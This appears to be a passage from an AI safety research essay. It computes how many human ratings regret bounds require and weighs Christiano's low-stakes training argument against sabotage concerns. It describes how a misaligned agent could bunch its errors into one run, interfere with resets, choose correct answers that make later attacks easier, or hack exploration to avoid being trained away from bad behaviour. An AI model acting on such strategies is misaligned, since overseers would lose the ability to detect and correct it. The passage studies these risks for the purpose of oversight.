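Suppose the reward is exactly linear in the 4,096 features of a model the size of LLaMA 7B, and we want an average regret of 0.01. The rate d√T implies about d²/ε² ratings, where ε is now the target for average regret:

4,096² / 0.01² ≈ 1.7 × 10¹¹.

If 10,000 people each rated 1,000 answers a day, this would take about 46 years. The figure leaves out constants and logarithms.

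The general eluder theorem includes them. We use the same reward scale as in the earlier ten-feature example, with noise scale 1/2 and weights of length at most 1/2. *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) bounds the eluder dimension of linear classes with the same constants as Russo and Van Roy's bound. At the required horizon, the dimension is at most 1.53 million by this bound, and β is about 319,000. The theorem then guarantees an average regret of 0.01 after about 7.8 × 10¹⁶ ratings, which would take the same 10,000 people 21 million years.

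This is about 470,000 times the first figure. Squaring the theorem's constant of 4 contributes a factor of 16. The rest comes from the bound on the eluder dimension, which is about 374 times the number of features, and from β, which is about 78 times the number of features.

A different proof doesn't reduce the number of ratings required. *Eluder-based Regret for Stochastic Contextual MDPs* (2022) bounds the sum of squared confidence widths, which for one-step problems is at most 6 · dim · β · log T, with the dimension taken at precision 1/√T. Combining this bound with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a requirement of about 6.8 × 10¹⁷ ratings. The coarser precision roughly halves the dimension, but the extra logarithm more than offsets this.

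Additional structure helps much more. When only s of the d weights are nonzero, Russo and Van Roy give a rate of √(sdT), up to logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Feedback for average regret 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Linear rewards, 4,096 features, no constants | 1.7 × 10¹¹ ratings |
| Same class, general eluder bound with constants | 7.8 × 10¹⁶ ratings |
| Same features, 20 nonzero weights, no constants | 8.2 × 10⁸ ratings |
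| Full information, 100-token texts | 5.4 × 10⁶ rounds |

The last row uses the exponential weights bound, which needs no linear structure but requires the learner to see the rewards of all 10⁴⁷⁰ texts in each of the 5.4 million rounds. No overseer could provide these rewards by rating texts one at a time.

Christiano points out that overseers can rate a random fraction of answers and still bound the expected regret on the rest. If they rate 1% of answers, the number of ratings in the table stays the same, but the model writes 100 times as many answers and its total regret is 100 times as large. An AI judge could supply ratings much faster than people, but this would help only if its ratings were accurate.

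### What an average still permits

A bound on average regret limits the number of errors but not when they happen. *Learning Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, notes that single errors can still occur under online training. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a setting in which serious sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. Suppose Z is 20 and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, with an error rate of 1%. If errors were independent, the agent would make 20 or more in about 0.3% of runs. But an average error rate of 1% over 100 runs also allows 1,000 errors in one run and none in the other 99. Buhl and colleagues would reset the agent and its data centre after each run to make coordination harder, but they acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset.

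The questioner in the exchange with Christiano raised a related problem. If a model's total regret is 1,000 below the proven limit, the model could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. In the first row of the table, the limit at the end of training is about 1.7 billion points. If the model has lost a tenth of that, the bound still allows it to earn nothing on roughly the next 1.5 billion answers.

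Christiano agreed that regret not incurred during training could still occur after deployment, and that incurring all of it during training was infeasible. He wanted only a lower bound on average performance. A run of 1,000 failures would still be a small part of training, and repeated tests of another model's robustness can be useful even if 10% of them fail. The questioner worried that people might provide new feedback too slowly once AI systems were doing most of the work. Christiano said this problem affects any machine learning system, and hoped that breaking questions into very simple ones would reduce or remove the need for human feedback.

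The online bound no longer applies once developers stop training. If prompts keep coming from one fixed distribution, developers could deploy a version of the model chosen at random from all rounds of training, and its expected regret would equal the training average. This guarantee doesn't hold if the distribution changes.

The comparison also depends on which functions F contains. Christiano's argument requires some model in the class to do the task well, and the linear bound requires the true reward to be in F, or close enough that misspecification adds little regret.

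The learner minimises regret on the ratings it receives, and systematic errors in those ratings don't average out as random ones do. If every rating is within b of the true reward on average, the true regret can exceed the measured regret by up to 2b per round, because the best answer may be underrated by b and the chosen one overrated by b. With b = 0.05, a measured average regret of 0.01 guarantees only that the true average is at most 0.11. Buhl and colleagues propose testing human judges on mathematics problems with known answers, but note that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check.

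Even perfect ratings don't determine which of several equally good answers a model picks. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes a misaligned model that always picks correct solutions, but picks the ones that make later attacks easier. If the ratings don't include that harm, the model's measured regret is zero.

Exploration is dangerous when the environment contains traps, meaning actions that can do irreversible damage. Whether any algorithm can have sublinear regret in such an environment, when the environment may also lie outside the hypothesis class, is on UK AISI's list of open problems. UK AISI suggests password-guessing games as the standard test case.

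### Checking exploration by experiment

Christiano didn't think exploration needed a proof, because he thought developers could tell whether training was working and he saw no adversary trying to make exploration fail. The questioner was surprised, because the agenda had been framed in terms of guarantees. An algorithm with only an exponential bound might work well for years until a hard instance came up, or a change of context might make many tasks harder to learn at once. The questioner asked whether the plan was to detect this at run time and then train more or switch to another method.

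In a low-stakes setting, that plan is reasonable for failures that ratings reveal, since each failure does little harm and developers can respond. It works less well for good answers the model has never tried, because their absence doesn't lower any rating. Exploration hacking also violates Christiano's assumption that there is no adversary.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a partial test in which developers sample many answers from a trusted model and check whether the best one beats the trained model's answer. If the trusted model writes a better answer at least three times in 10,000, then 10,000 samples have a 95% chance of including one. If it does so only once in a billion samples, they will almost certainly not include one.
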